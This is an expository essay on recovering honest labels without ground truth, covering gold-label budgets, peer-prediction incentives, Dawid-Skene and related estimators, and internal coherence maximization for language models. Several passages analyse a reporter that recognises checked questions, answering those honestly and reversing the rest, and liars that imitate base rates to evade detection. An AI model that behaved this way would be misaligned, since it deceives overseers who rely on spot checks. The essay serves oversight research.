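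More judgments cannot replace the gold labels either. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines judges that compare pairs of answers and may favour long or neatly formatted ones. The comparisons don't show whether a judge prefers long answers because they are long or because they are better, so they can't be used to estimate the bias and subtract it, as developers have tried to do. In 48 sets of real judgments, every assumed size of the bias fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. A test based on ten or more trusted reference items never wrongly called for a correction in 6,000 decisions, though the paper's sample is compatible with an error rate of up to 6%. Where the correction was justified, it greatly improved the rankings from five cheap judges but did nothing for the most capable ones.

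### A different rule for each topic

Five gold labels settle the reading of a reporter who is right on 90% or 10% of all claims. If the reporter may be honest about chemistry and reversed about tax law, five labels on chemistry are no help with tax law. With ten topics, the developer needs labels for each:

| Labels per topic | Total labels | Chance of reading all ten topics correctly |
|---|---|---|
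| 1 | 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 30 | 75% |
| 5 | 50 | 92% |
| 7 | 70 | 97% |

Pooling the gold labels across topics can hide reversed answers on some of them. A reporter that would otherwise be right 90% of the time, but reverses its answers on one topic in ten, is still right on 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of claims overall. The developer would correctly conclude that the reporter is mostly honest, and would then believe the reversed answers too. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that the error rates of language models acting as judges can similarly vary across the data, and gives a version of its correction that allows for this.

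The table also assumes that the developer knows where one topic ends and the next begins. If she doesn't, she can sample claims at random and look for clusters of mismatches. Suppose an otherwise perfect reporter reverses its answers on an unknown 1% of claims. The chance that n random labels all miss this 1% is 0.99ⁿ, so she needs 299 labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reversed answer. She then still has to work out what distinguishes the reversed claims from the rest.

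In the worst case, the rule can differ for every question. The loss that trains a truth probe allows this on the training questions, and so does majority voting when a model memorizes an arbitrary answer key. Each gold label then determines only one answer. A few labels can determine a probe's sign only to the extent that the probe applies the same sign to every question.

### Questions that nobody can check

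Gold labels help the developer tell honesty from reversal because honest and reversed reports match the labels at different rates. In the 90-or-10 example, each match multiplies the odds in favour of honesty by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each mismatch divides them by 9.

Now suppose the alternative to an honest reporter can recognize checkable questions, and is right on 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Both reporters match 90% of the gold labels, so each match multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and each mismatch by 0.1/0.1. Both factors equal 1, so even a million labels would not change the developer's odds.

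The gold labels regain some of their value if the reporter can't always tell which questions have them. If it mistakes one gold question in ten for an uncheckable one and reverses its answer, it will match 82% of the labels instead of 90%. The developer needs about 200 labels to tell these rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way. She also has to know how accurate an honest reporter would be, or she will attribute the 82% to ordinary mistakes.

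Gold questions therefore need to look like all the others, which is hard to ensure if an organiser reuses them. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (Goel and Faltings, 2018) cites research by Checco, Bates and Demartini showing that crowd workers can easily leak repeated gold questions to each other. It is safer to collect all the reports first and then draw questions at random for verification, because reporters cannot know which questions will be checked when they answer.

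But a random draw is only useful if people can verify whichever question comes up. Suppose they can verify only the easiest 200 of the 1,000 claims in the running example. A reporter that can distinguish easy claims from hard ones can answer the easy ones honestly and reverse its answers on the hard ones, without predicting which claims people will check. Even if people label all 200, the labels are compatible with both honesty and reversal on the other 800.

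Label-free rewards don't fill this gap. If both reporters are honest on the easy claims and reverse their answers on the hard ones, they earn the full reward for agreement and pass every check against a gold label.

The reporter need not intend any of this. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator produces a similar pattern just by reporting what a person would believe. Only experiments can settle whether real models tend to carry honesty over from easy questions to hard ones.

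Corrections for model judges have the same weakness, because they assume that the labelled answers represent the rest. If a judge overrates answers by 2 points on easy questions and 20 on hard ones, a correction learned from easy questions leaves the scores on hard ones 18 points too high. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of these methods assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer methods, including the paper's own, let the evaluator use earlier results to choose what to label next, but they still need someone who can supply the label.

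A developer with a limited budget may therefore do better to spend it on a few hard questions than on many easy ones. A team of experts might need weeks to settle one disputed claim in biology. But if the reporter follows a single rule on hard questions and is right on either 90% or 10% of them, labels for five such claims, drawn at random, are more useful than labels for any number of easy ones. For forecasts, the developer can wait until some of the events have happened. Neither approach works for questions whose answers nobody will ever learn.

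### Spot checks and cheap signals

When the reporters are people who respond to payment, gold labels can also motivate them to be accurate. An organiser who checks a few random reports and pays for accuracy gives everyone a reason to be accurate on every report. She could combine these *spot checks* with peer prediction by paying for agreement with other reporters wherever she doesn't check. This should, it seems, reduce the number of checks she needs.

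Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that peer prediction, which scores reports against each other, increases the number of gold labels needed. Their main example is students who grade one another's essays. A student can put effort into reading an essay carefully, or just glance at something like its length or formatting. These features may have nothing to do with quality, but all the students see them, so they can use them to agree with each other.

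Take essays that deserve either a pass or a fail, in equal numbers. A careful student gives the right grade 90% of the time, at a cost in effort worth 0.04. Half of the essays look neat, whatever their quality. The payment is agreement minus chance agreement, as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, and the organiser's own grades are always right:

| What all students do | Average payment from peers | Average payment when checked |
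|---|---|---|
| Grade carefully and honestly | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Grade carefully and reverse every grade | 0.32 | −0.40 |
| Pass the neat essays | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose first that the organiser pays a flat amount for the grades she doesn't check. If she checks a share p of the grades, careful grading raises a student's expected payment by 0.40p and costs the student 0.04, so it is worthwhile when p is at least 10%, whatever the other students do.

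Now suppose she pays for agreement with peers instead of the flat amount. For honest grading to pay at least as much as everyone's passing the neat essays, p has to satisfy

0.40p + 0.32(1 − p) − 0.04 ≥ 0.50(1 − p),

which means checking 38% of grades. Even then, passing the neat essays remains an equilibrium. A student who alone starts to read carefully gives up 0.50 on every unchecked essay, and it takes checks on 60% of grades to make that worthwhile.

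Gao and colleagues prove that the comparison has this result whenever students would get a higher reward by coordinating on the low-effort signal than by being honest, if careful judgment took no effort and nobody checked. They show that, under assumptions they consider natural, this condition holds for every peer-prediction scheme they knew of that works without knowledge of the prior. They also show that without any checks, no such scheme can make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward in all settings. Their proof resembles the argument about the two towns. The scheme's rewards depend only on reports, so if one pattern of signals gets a higher reward than another, then in some possible world the first pattern is the low-effort signal and the second is the careful judgment.

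Joint lying is easier to discourage than shared laziness. In the example, any checking makes honest grading pay more than reversed grading. This is enough to make reversal unprofitable for every student if unchecked grades earn a flat payment. But if the payment for unchecked grades depends on peers' grades, a student whose classmates all reverse their grades would still lose by being honest unless the organiser checks at least 44% of grades.

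In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reply that the result depends on three modelling choices. One is that Gao and colleagues add up payments task by task, whereas tournaments that pay people by rank often motivate effort more cheaply. Another is that they fix the size of the payments. If the organiser in the example paid ten times as much for checked grades, she would need to check only 1% of grades with flat payments and about 5% with peer prediction. Goel and Faltings object that organisers often cannot raise payments this far, and compare the idea to a railway that rarely inspects tickets and so has to set enormous fines.

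The third choice in Gao and colleagues' model, that everyone receives exactly the same low-effort signal, matters most. If students agreed on neatness only 70% of the time, coordinating on it would pay 0.20 instead of 0.50. Honest grading would then be the better-paid equilibrium, at 0.28 after the cost of effort, even without any checks. Whether peer prediction helps or harms therefore depends on whether people agree more about the low-effort signal than about the signal they get from honest grading.

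Xu and colleagues measure a payment scheme's value by the share of tasks that an organiser would have to check to motivate people equally well. In one of their simulations, 50 people did 50 tasks each. At a moderately high level of effort, payments based on mutual information motivated people as well as checking slightly less than half of the tasks, and payments for simple agreement did as well as checking more than 60%. But the simulated people always reported their signals truthfully, so these figures measure only how well a scheme motivates effort, and they aren't a reason to prefer simple agreement where people might all give the same answer.

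Xu and colleagues also accept that low-effort signals could be a very strong objection in practice. People who rate a language model's answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true, so if they are paid for agreeing, they may reward confident falsehoods. Kong and Schoenebeck have proposed a scheme that also pays careful reporters for predicting the low-effort signal, but it assumes that careful reporters can see what careless ones see.

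### Passing trust along a chain

Goel and Faltings use a few gold tasks to estimate the accuracy of a large crowd of workers. Their mechanism gives gold tasks to a small first group and measures each worker's accuracy. It then gives other workers some of the tasks that the first group has done, and infers the other workers' accuracy from how often their answers agree with the first group's.

For yes-or-no tasks, suppose a worker with known accuracy a and a newcomer with unknown accuracy b make independent errors, and each is equally accurate on true and false claims. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Solving for b gives

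b = (agreement − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1).

In the running example, the first reporter is right 90% of the time and the two reporters agree on 74% of claims, so the formula gives the second an accuracy of (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 80%. If the second reporter reverses her answers, agreement drops to 26% and the formula gives 20%. Using a known liar as the standard would work just as well. If gold tasks showed that the first reporter was right 10% of the time, she would agree with an honest second reporter on 26% of claims, and the formula would again give 80% for the second.

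The mechanism pays each worker in proportion to the sum of her accuracies on true and false claims, minus 1. A worker who is right 80% of the time earns 0.6 if she answers honestly, −0.6 if she reverses her answers, and 0 if she always gives the same answer. Her payment depends only on her own accuracy. Goel and Faltings prove that honesty is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, provided that each worker's signals are informative enough and that she shares many tasks with her peer. In their simulations, 30 gold tasks for five workers were enough to reward 25 workers in the next round, then 125, then 625. Honest workers earned positive rewards and those who relabelled their answers earned negative ones, even when the crowd contained both.

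The proof also assumes that errors are independent, and the mechanism can give badly wrong results if they aren't. If the second reporter gets all the same claims wrong as the first, plus another 100, the two agree on 90% of claims. The formula then gives the second reporter an accuracy of 100%, although she is right only 80% of the time. For the two readers of one bad reference book, it gives an accuracy of 275%, which is impossible and would at least alert the organiser to a problem.

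Another assumption is that each worker applies the same rule to every task in her batch. Suppose a worker in the first group recognizes the gold tasks, answers them honestly and reverses her answers to the rest. The mechanism rates her as 90% accurate and uses her other answers as the standard for the next group. A newcomer who is right 80% of the time and answers honestly will agree with those answers on 26% of tasks, so the mechanism will rate her as 20% accurate and pay her −0.6. If she reverses all her answers instead, she will earn 0.6, and her answers can become the standard for the group after that.

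## Assumptions about accuracy and base rates

Goel and Faltings needed gold tasks to measure the accuracy of the first workers in their chain. With three reporters who make independent errors, an organiser can estimate everyone's accuracy without gold tasks, but two opposite solutions fit the reports equally well. To choose between them, she can assume something about the reporters, such as that most do better than chance, or about the questions, such as that most of the claims are true.

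### Three reporters and two solutions

A third reporter, who is right 70% of the time, joins the two in the running example. Half of the claims are true and all errors are independent, so the correlation between two reporters is the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. The first and second agree on 74% of claims, so their correlation is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. The first and third agree on 66%, which gives 0.32. The second and third agree on 62%, which gives 0.24.

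Let a, b and c be how much more often each reporter is right than wrong, so that 90% accuracy corresponds to 0.8. With independent errors, each correlation is a product of two of these numbers:

ab = 0.48, ac = 0.32, bc = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

a² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so a is 0.8 or −0.8. If a is 0.8, then b is 0.6 and c is 0.4, and the reporters are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of claims. If a is −0.8, the other two are also negative, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%.

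With two reporters, the organiser would have only the equation ab = 0.48, which has infinitely many solutions. The third reporter reduces these to two. Adding more reporters can't reduce them to one, because reversing every sign leaves every product unchanged.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extended this to any number of yes-or-no classifiers and any base rate. They measure *balanced accuracy*, the average of a classifier's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones, so a classifier that labels every claim true scores 50% even if most claims are true. Their method finds a number for each classifier such that the product of any two classifiers' numbers matches their observed covariance. These numbers rank the classifiers by balanced accuracy, but flipping the sign of every number fits the covariances equally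 well and reverses the ranking. Parisi and colleagues choose between the two rankings by assuming that most classifiers are better than random.

This is what happens to the three reporters under that assumption:

| Who reverses their answers | Actual accuracy of the reports | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90%, 80%, 70% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| The third | 90%, 80%, 30% | 90%, 80%, 30% |
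| The second and third | 90%, 20%, 30% | 10%, 80%, 70% |
| All three | 10%, 20%, 30% | 90%, 80%, 70% |

The method correctly identifies a lone liar. When two of the three lie, it rates the only honest reporter as the liar.

No set of reports can disprove the assumption that most reporters do better than chance. If most reporters do worse than chance by an answer key that fits the reports, most do better than chance by the key with every answer reversed, and the reports are the same under both keys.

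### How many reporters have to be good?

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent classifiers answering 600 questions. In at least 80% of runs, the classifier whose number had the largest absolute value was the most accurate. But they drew the balanced accuracies uniformly from 30% to 80%, so on average about 60 of the 100 classifiers beat chance, and the best were further from chance than the worst. A designer who knew that the best were further from chance could also use that as an anchor.

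A coordinated minority can outweigh an honest majority. Parisi and colleagues also studied a *cartel*, a group whose members all try to match their own secret answer key. If that key is unrelated to the truth, their method ignores the cartel as long as the honest reporters have more total weight. When half of the answers in each key are "true", a reporter's weight is the square of the difference between the fraction of answers that match her group's key and the fraction that don't. An honest reporter who is right 75% of the time therefore has a weight of (0.75 − 0.25)² = 0.25, while a cartel member who always matches the secret key has a weight of 1. At those weights, a cartel of 21 would outweigh 79 honest reporters.

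The reports can reveal a cartel, because one number per reporter can't reproduce all the covariances when a cartel exists, but they don't show which of the two groups is tracking the truth.

The assumption is especially hard to justify when nobody knows what the classifiers should be looking for. Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, used a refined version of the method to look for signs of unknown particles in simulated collisions. They assume that more than half of their classifiers beat chance, but they point out that a classifier that detects one kind of signal may do badly on another. The assumption could therefore hold for only some undiscovered particles.

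### The starting guess in Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene studied this problem in 1979, using doctors' judgments. Their method guesses the right answers and estimates each reporter's error rates from that guess. It then uses the error rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to accurate reporters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Each round raises the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed reports under the current estimates.

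The usual starting guess is a majority vote. For the three reporters above, the majority is right on 90.2% of claims. The reporters agree with it on 89%, 85% and 77% of claims. These are the first estimates of their accuracy, and later rounds bring them closer to 90%, 80% and 70%. If the organiser instead started with the reverse of the majority vote, each estimate would be 100% minus the original, and the estimates would approach 10%, 20% and 30%.

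Statisticians call this ambiguity *label switching*. The likelihood has an equally high peak for each relabelling. It can also have lower peaks, and Parisi and colleagues warn that the method may stop at one of these if the starting guess is poor.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the method to language models that judge other models' answers. It decides which category is which by agreement with the majority vote, without gold labels. It then measures how uncertain a panel of judges is about each item. Swapping the categories doesn't change this measure, so a panel that was systematically wrong would look just as certain as one that was systematically right.

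Other researchers build the assumption into the calculation. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models, using prior probabilities that favour accurate labellers and starting values from 400 human annotations. With only two labellers, many combinations of error rates fit the labels, so the result depends heavily on the priors and starting values.

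### Impossible accuracies as a warning

The calculation with three reporters depends on independent errors as well as on the choice of sign. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) proves that when three yes-or-no classifiers make independent errors, the equations always have exactly two solutions, one of which is correct. If the errors are not independent, the same equations can give impossible results, so the reports can sometimes show that the independence assumption is false.

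For example, if the second reporter again shares all the first one's mistakes and adds 100 of her own, their correlation is 0.8 instead of 0.48. The equations give

a² = 0.8 × 0.32 / 0.24 ≈ 1.07,

and the first reporter's accuracy comes out at about 102%. If all three pairs disagreed more often than they agreed, a² would be negative and a would not even be a real number.

Corrada-Emmanuel trained trios of classifiers on separate features of the same data and discarded trios that produced such results. The estimates from the remaining trios were sometimes accurate to about 1%, but even small correlations between errors could still make them less accurate. This effect is largest when a classifier is close to chance.

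Dependent errors can also produce plausible but wrong estimates. Suppose the two readers of one bad reference book are each right on 59% of claims, and a third reporter, who judges independently, is right on 90%. The readers' correlation with each other is 0.81, and each has a correlation of 0.144 with the third reporter. For each reader, the equations give a² = 0.81 × 0.144 / 0.144 = 0.81, which implies an accuracy of 95%. The third reporter's estimated accuracy is 58%.

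These figures are exactly how often each of the three reporters agrees with the book. Once we know what the book says about a claim, the three reports are independent, so the book fits the equations as well as the truth would. Assuming that most reporters beat chance doesn't help, because all three do.

Whether errors are independent matters for panels of language models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges with correlated errors provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) notes that without independence, the reports can only narrow the possibilities to a range.

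### What disagreement can disprove

The reports are more likely to contradict an organiser who assumes more than "better than chance". The first two reporters disagree on 260 of the 1,000 claims. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so together they make at least 260 mistakes and cannot both be right on more than 87% of claims. An organiser who had assumed that both were at least 90% accurate would know she was mistaken. This is true however the reporters' errors are related.

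In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) proposes alarms that go off when no possible answer key would let all the judges meet a required level of accuracy. The alarms can't show which judge falls short, and they don't go off when all the judges give the same wrong answers. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) adds that complete agreement between two experts rules out nothing.

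One of the two reporters is also right on each of the 260 claims, so their accuracies cannot both be below 13%. Disagreement therefore rules out very high and very low accuracies equally, leaving a range symmetrical around 50%.

The alarms are also weaker than they may appear. In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders compare 25 pairs of chatbot responses. One grader judged the first response better 5 times, the second better 10 times and the two tied 10 times. The other gave these verdicts 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would make both graders more than 50% accurate on each of the three kinds of pair. This appears to be an error, because a key in which the first response is better in 7 pairs, the second is better in 13 and 5 are ties would do so. The first grader could be right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, and the second on 4, 13 and 3. The alarm should therefore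 not have gone off, even though, judged by human experts' votes, one grader was right on only 1 of the 4 pairs in which the first response was better, and the other on only 1 of 7 ties.

### Knowing how many claims are true

The organiser may know more about the questions than about the reporters. If 80% of claims are true, a reporter who is right 90% of the time says "true" on

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

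of them. If she reverses her answers, she says "true" on 26%. The organiser can tell these apart by counting, without verifying a single claim.

The gap between the two rates is (2r − 1)(2p − 1), where r is the base rate of "true" and p is the reporter's accuracy. It shrinks to nothing as the base rate approaches 50%. For a reporter who is right on either 90% or 10% of claims:

| Base rate of "true" | Honest reporter says "true" | Reversed reporter says "true" | Reports needed for an error below 5% |
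|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 26% | 11 |
| 60% | 58% | 42% | about 100 |
| 51% | 50.8% | 49.2% | about 10,600 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Corrada-Emmanuel's 2023 paper suggests choosing between the two solutions in this way for a dataset of Americans' incomes, few of which exceed $50,000 a year. Conversely, someone who trusts the classifiers can use them to find out which category is more common.

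The base rate can also help when there is only one question. For a single forecasting task, Kong and Schoenebeck designed a payment that makes honesty a strict equilibrium if the organiser knows the base rate, the forecasters' information is independent given the outcome, and some mild conditions hold.

If the organiser is wrong about which answer is more common, she will choose the lie. Suppose she believes that 80% of claims are true when only 20% are. The honest reporter says "true" on 26% of claims, so the organiser takes the reporter for a liar and reverses the answers, leaving 10% of them correct.

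The reports can expose some mistaken base rates but not others. Suppose 80% of claims are true and three independent reporters are right on 90%, 80% and 70% of claims. Their reports fit only one other possibility equally well, in which 20% of claims are true and the reporters are right on 10%, 20% and 30%. An organiser who believes that 70% of claims are true can discover her mistake, because the reports fit neither possibility with that base rate. If she believes that 20% are true, the reports can't reveal her mistake, because they fit that base rate perfectly.

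Knowing the overall base rate also gives no protection on topics where half the claims are true. If 200 of the 1,000 claims are about tax law and 100 of those are true, a reporter who knows every answer can reverse all 200 without changing how often she says "true". To detect reversals within a topic, the organiser would need to know that topic's base rate, and for tax law even that wouldn't help.

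### A liar who imitates the expected rate

A reporter who knows about the test can add random answers to her lies until she says "true" as often as an honest person would. If 80% of claims are true and signals are right 90% of the time, an honest reporter says "true" on 74% of claims. The liar can match that rate by saying "true" whenever her signal is "false" and 65% of the time when her signal is "true".

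This passes the test but destroys most of her information. The last column is the mutual information between her reports and those of an honest second reporter who is right 80% of the time:

| First reporter's rule | Says "true" | Right | Information about the truth (bits) | Reward (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 74% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.097 |
| Swap | 26% | 10% | 0.36 | 0.097 |
| Swap with imitation | 74% | 55% | 0.06 | 0.013 |

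She gives up about 86% of her reward. At most 200 of the 740 claims she calls true can be false, so at least 540 of her answers are right.

For any expected rate s of at least 50%, a liar of this kind can keep at most a fraction (1 − s)/s of the absolute value of the determinant that honesty would give. This is 35% for s = 74% and 100% for s = 50%, where she can swap every answer and still match the expected rate. An expected rate above 50% therefore reduces the reward for lying, which discourages someone who wants the reward but won't stop a person who has a stronger reason to mislead.

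### Scoring against a noisy answer

An organiser who knows how often another reporter errs can use that reporter's answers as a substitute for gold labels. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to correct the payment for the errors. Let S(report, answer) be the payment the organiser would make if she knew the right answer. Let e₁ be the share of true claims that the other reporter calls false, and e₀ the share of false claims that she calls true. When the other reporter says "true", the corrected payment is

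[(1 − e₀) × S(report, "true") − e₁ × S(report, "false")] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

When she says "false", "true" and "false" trade places in the formula, and so do e₁ and e₀.

If S is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the other reporter is right on 80% of both kinds of claim, a match pays 0.8/0.6 = 1.33 and a mismatch pays −0.2/0.6 = −0.33. A right answer matches 80% of the time, so on average it earns 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, while a wrong answer earns 0. The average payment is the same as if the organiser had checked every claim.

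As in Goel and Faltings's chain, scoring answers against a known liar's reports works just as well as scoring them against an honest reporter's. If the other reporter reverses her answers, both of her error rates are 80%, a match scores −0.33 and a mismatch 1.33, and right answers still score 1 on average.

The formula requires only that e₁ + e₀ not equal 1. When the sum is 1, the reference reporter's answers are unrelated to the truth and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is near 1, the payments swing widely. For example, if the reference reporter is right 55% of the time, a match pays 5.5 and a mismatch pays −4.5.

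Whether the two error rates sum to less or more than 1 distinguishes honest reports from reversed ones. Reversing every answer turns each error rate e into 1 − e, so a sum of 0.4 becomes 1.6. Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, assume that the sum is below 1 for the signals reporters observe. They prove that this is equivalent to a "true" signal making "true" more likely than it was before, and a "false" signal making "false" more likely.

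A reporter's two error rates add up to less than 1 exactly when her balanced accuracy is above 50%, which is what Parisi and colleagues mean by "better than random". She can meet this condition and still be wrong on most claims. If 80% of claims are true, and she calls 70% of the true ones false and 10% of the false ones true, she is right on 42% of claims. Yet her error rates add up to 0.8, and when she says "true" the claim is true 92% of the time.

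### One bit about the base rate

The organiser usually doesn't know the error rates, so Liu and Chen's surrogate scoring method estimates them by giving each task to three people. It uses how often one person says "true", how often two people do, and how often all three do. If 80% of claims are true and everyone is right 80% of the time, these frequencies are 68%, 52% and 41.12%. They would be the same if 20% of claims were true and everyone were right 20% of the time.

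Liu and Chen prove that one more bit of information, whether more than half of the claims are true, is enough to choose between these worlds. They also argue that at least one bit is necessary, and prove that matches among four or more people add nothing.

With this bit and enough people and tasks, honesty is each person's best strategy whatever the others do, provided that each person uses one rule for all her tasks and the others' reports carry some information. If everyone else reverses their answers, the method estimates error rates that add up to more than 1 and rewards a person for disagreeing with them. On seven datasets of human judgments, the method's scores ranked reports in much the same order as scores based on the right answers.

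If the organiser has the bit wrong, she concludes that honest people are lying, and the corrected payment gives everyone a reason to reverse their answers. She can't detect the error from the reports, because both worlds produce the same three figures.

*Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction* gives most tasks to only one person. It trains a classifier on the other people's labels and compares each report with the classifier's prediction. Liu and Chen prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium under this method and that everyone reversing their labels is not an equilibrium. These results require features that predict the true labels better than chance, enough data, and unequal base rates that the organiser knows.

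The organiser gives a few tasks to two people to estimate the error rates. Even if the organiser knows the exact base rate, matches between only two people can fit two different sets of error rates. Suppose that 80% of claims are true and everyone is right 60% of the time. People say "true" on 56% of claims, and two people agree on 52%. Liars could imitate both figures by saying "true" on 52% of true claims and 72% of false ones. With three reports per claim, all three people would say "true" on 18.6% of claims in the first group and 18.7% in the second, so the organiser would need tens of thousands of claims to tell the groups apart.

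Neither method can break the tie when exactly half of the claims are true. Liu and Chen suggest adding tasks with known answers to make one category more common. Adding 250 claims known to be true to 1,000 claims split evenly between true and false would raise the base rate to 60%. But those 250 claims are gold labels, and the organiser could learn which way to read the reports just by checking how often people call those claims true.

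## Relying on the concepts of a pretrained model

Liu and Chen's methods can't distinguish honest reports from reversed ones when exactly half of the claims are true. A pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict text, may be able to. People usually write "true" after claims they accept and "false" after claims they reject, so the model learns to predict which word follows each claim, as well as how common each word is overall.

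*Sequence-Level Unsupervised Training in Speech Recognition* (2026) gives a general condition for this kind of anchor. Unlabelled data cannot distinguish two labels if swapping them leaves the prior probability of label sequences unchanged. A pretrained model can therefore serve as an anchor only if swapping "true" and "false" changes the probabilities it assigns.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

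In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues use this anchor in a method called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). ICM searches for labels that a pretrained model can easily predict from one another. Each example is a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is" and a label, "True" or "False". To score a set of labels, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every label and adds up the logarithms:

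P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. This sum, the *mutual predictability*, is high when all the labels seem to follow one concept that the model knows, such as mathematical correctness.

It can also be high when every label is "True". ICM therefore subtracts I(D), a count of the pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

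Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, so a rise of 0.02 in the mutual predictability makes up for one point of penalty. The penalty alone left many inconsistencies, so the search also repairs them directly:

1. Choose about eight examples, label them at random and repair any inconsistencies.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given the others.
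3. If the new label conflicts with an existing one, try every consistent way of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount Δ, keep it with probability e^(−Δ/T), then return to step 2.

The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls as the search continues. The search accepts a 10-point drop in U 37% of the time at the first step but only 0.04% at step 1,000. Early on, it can therefore abandon a poor set of labels even if the next few changes lower the score. The developer then puts the finished labels into a prompt as examples or uses them to fine-tune the model.

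### What a flip does to the score

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of claims. The first pair is "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "lying is more harmless than honesty". The second makes the same two comparisons between writing correct code and hacking the tests. Because "A beats B" contradicts "B beats A", each pair must have one claim labelled true and one labelled false, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them are right about one pair and wrong about the other, so the labels within each predict each other poorly. The other two are the correct labelling and its complete flip.

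Flipping the labels obeys the rule because every pair still has one true and one false claim. According to Wen and colleagues, the correct labelling scores higher because the model assigns a higher probability to the two sensible claims both being "True" than to both being "False". This preference comes from pretraining.

Their rule for mathematics problems can detect some complete flips. Under this rule, two solutions with different final answers can both be wrong, but they can't both be right. If a question has two different wrong answers, a complete flip labels both "True" and breaks the rule. The rule can't detect a flip if there is only one right answer and one wrong one.

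The model's preference for ordinary meanings may have surprisingly little effect on ICM's score. Imagine a reader that initially gives a 99% chance to the labels using "true" and "false" normally and a 1% chance to the words being swapped. If the words are used normally, each label has a 90% chance of matching the reader's own judgment of the claim, and if they are swapped, a 10% chance. We can compare a set of labels that all match the reader's judgments with the same set flipped:

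| Number of labels | Advantage of the matching set in mutual predictability (bits) | Advantage in the probability of the whole set (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.0002 | 6.6 |

Each flipped label multiplies the odds of a swap by 9, so three are enough to overcome the initial odds of 99 to 1 against it. The reader then predicts further flipped labels almost as confidently as normal ones. Mutual predictability scores how well each label can be predicted from all the others, so a large flipped set scores almost as well as the original. The probability of the whole set still favours the original by log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, because it includes the initial odds against a swap.

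With a reader like this, the start of the search matters more than the final score. Eight random labels usually include similar numbers of right and wrong ones, so the reader mostly relies on the ordinary meaning of "true". The labels it adds then reinforce that meaning.

Wen and colleagues did not report how a completely flipped set of labels would score. In their closest test, they started the search with only wrong labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The accuracy of Llama 8B dropped only moderately, which they attribute to the search gradually correcting its early mistakes. Eight wrong labels would have made the imaginary reader almost certain that the words were swapped, so the ordinary meanings seem to be more firmly fixed in the real model.

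### Matching gold labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with models trained on gold labels. They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the truth probe from Burns and colleagues:

| Task | ICM | Gold labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Recognizing true answers (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
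| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5%, with ordinary human labels | 53.0% |

Unlike CCS, ICM doesn't need gold labels to decide which answer means "true", because its output is already the word "True" or "False".

On another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM was right about 80% of the time, about the same as with gold labels, while five human annotators averaged 60%. The method can therefore bring out an ability that people lack, if the model already has it.

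Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a version of ICM adapted to larger datasets to label which response was more helpful, harmless and honest in each of 5,000 comparisons. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to score the assistant's responses during training. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, rated the finished assistant about as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The ICM-trained assistant did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. However, the reward model trained on ICM's labels was less accurate on average than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

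Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible. They decided that the better poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance because this preference isn't part of what the model has learned about good poetry, or, in their terms, isn't *salient* to the model.

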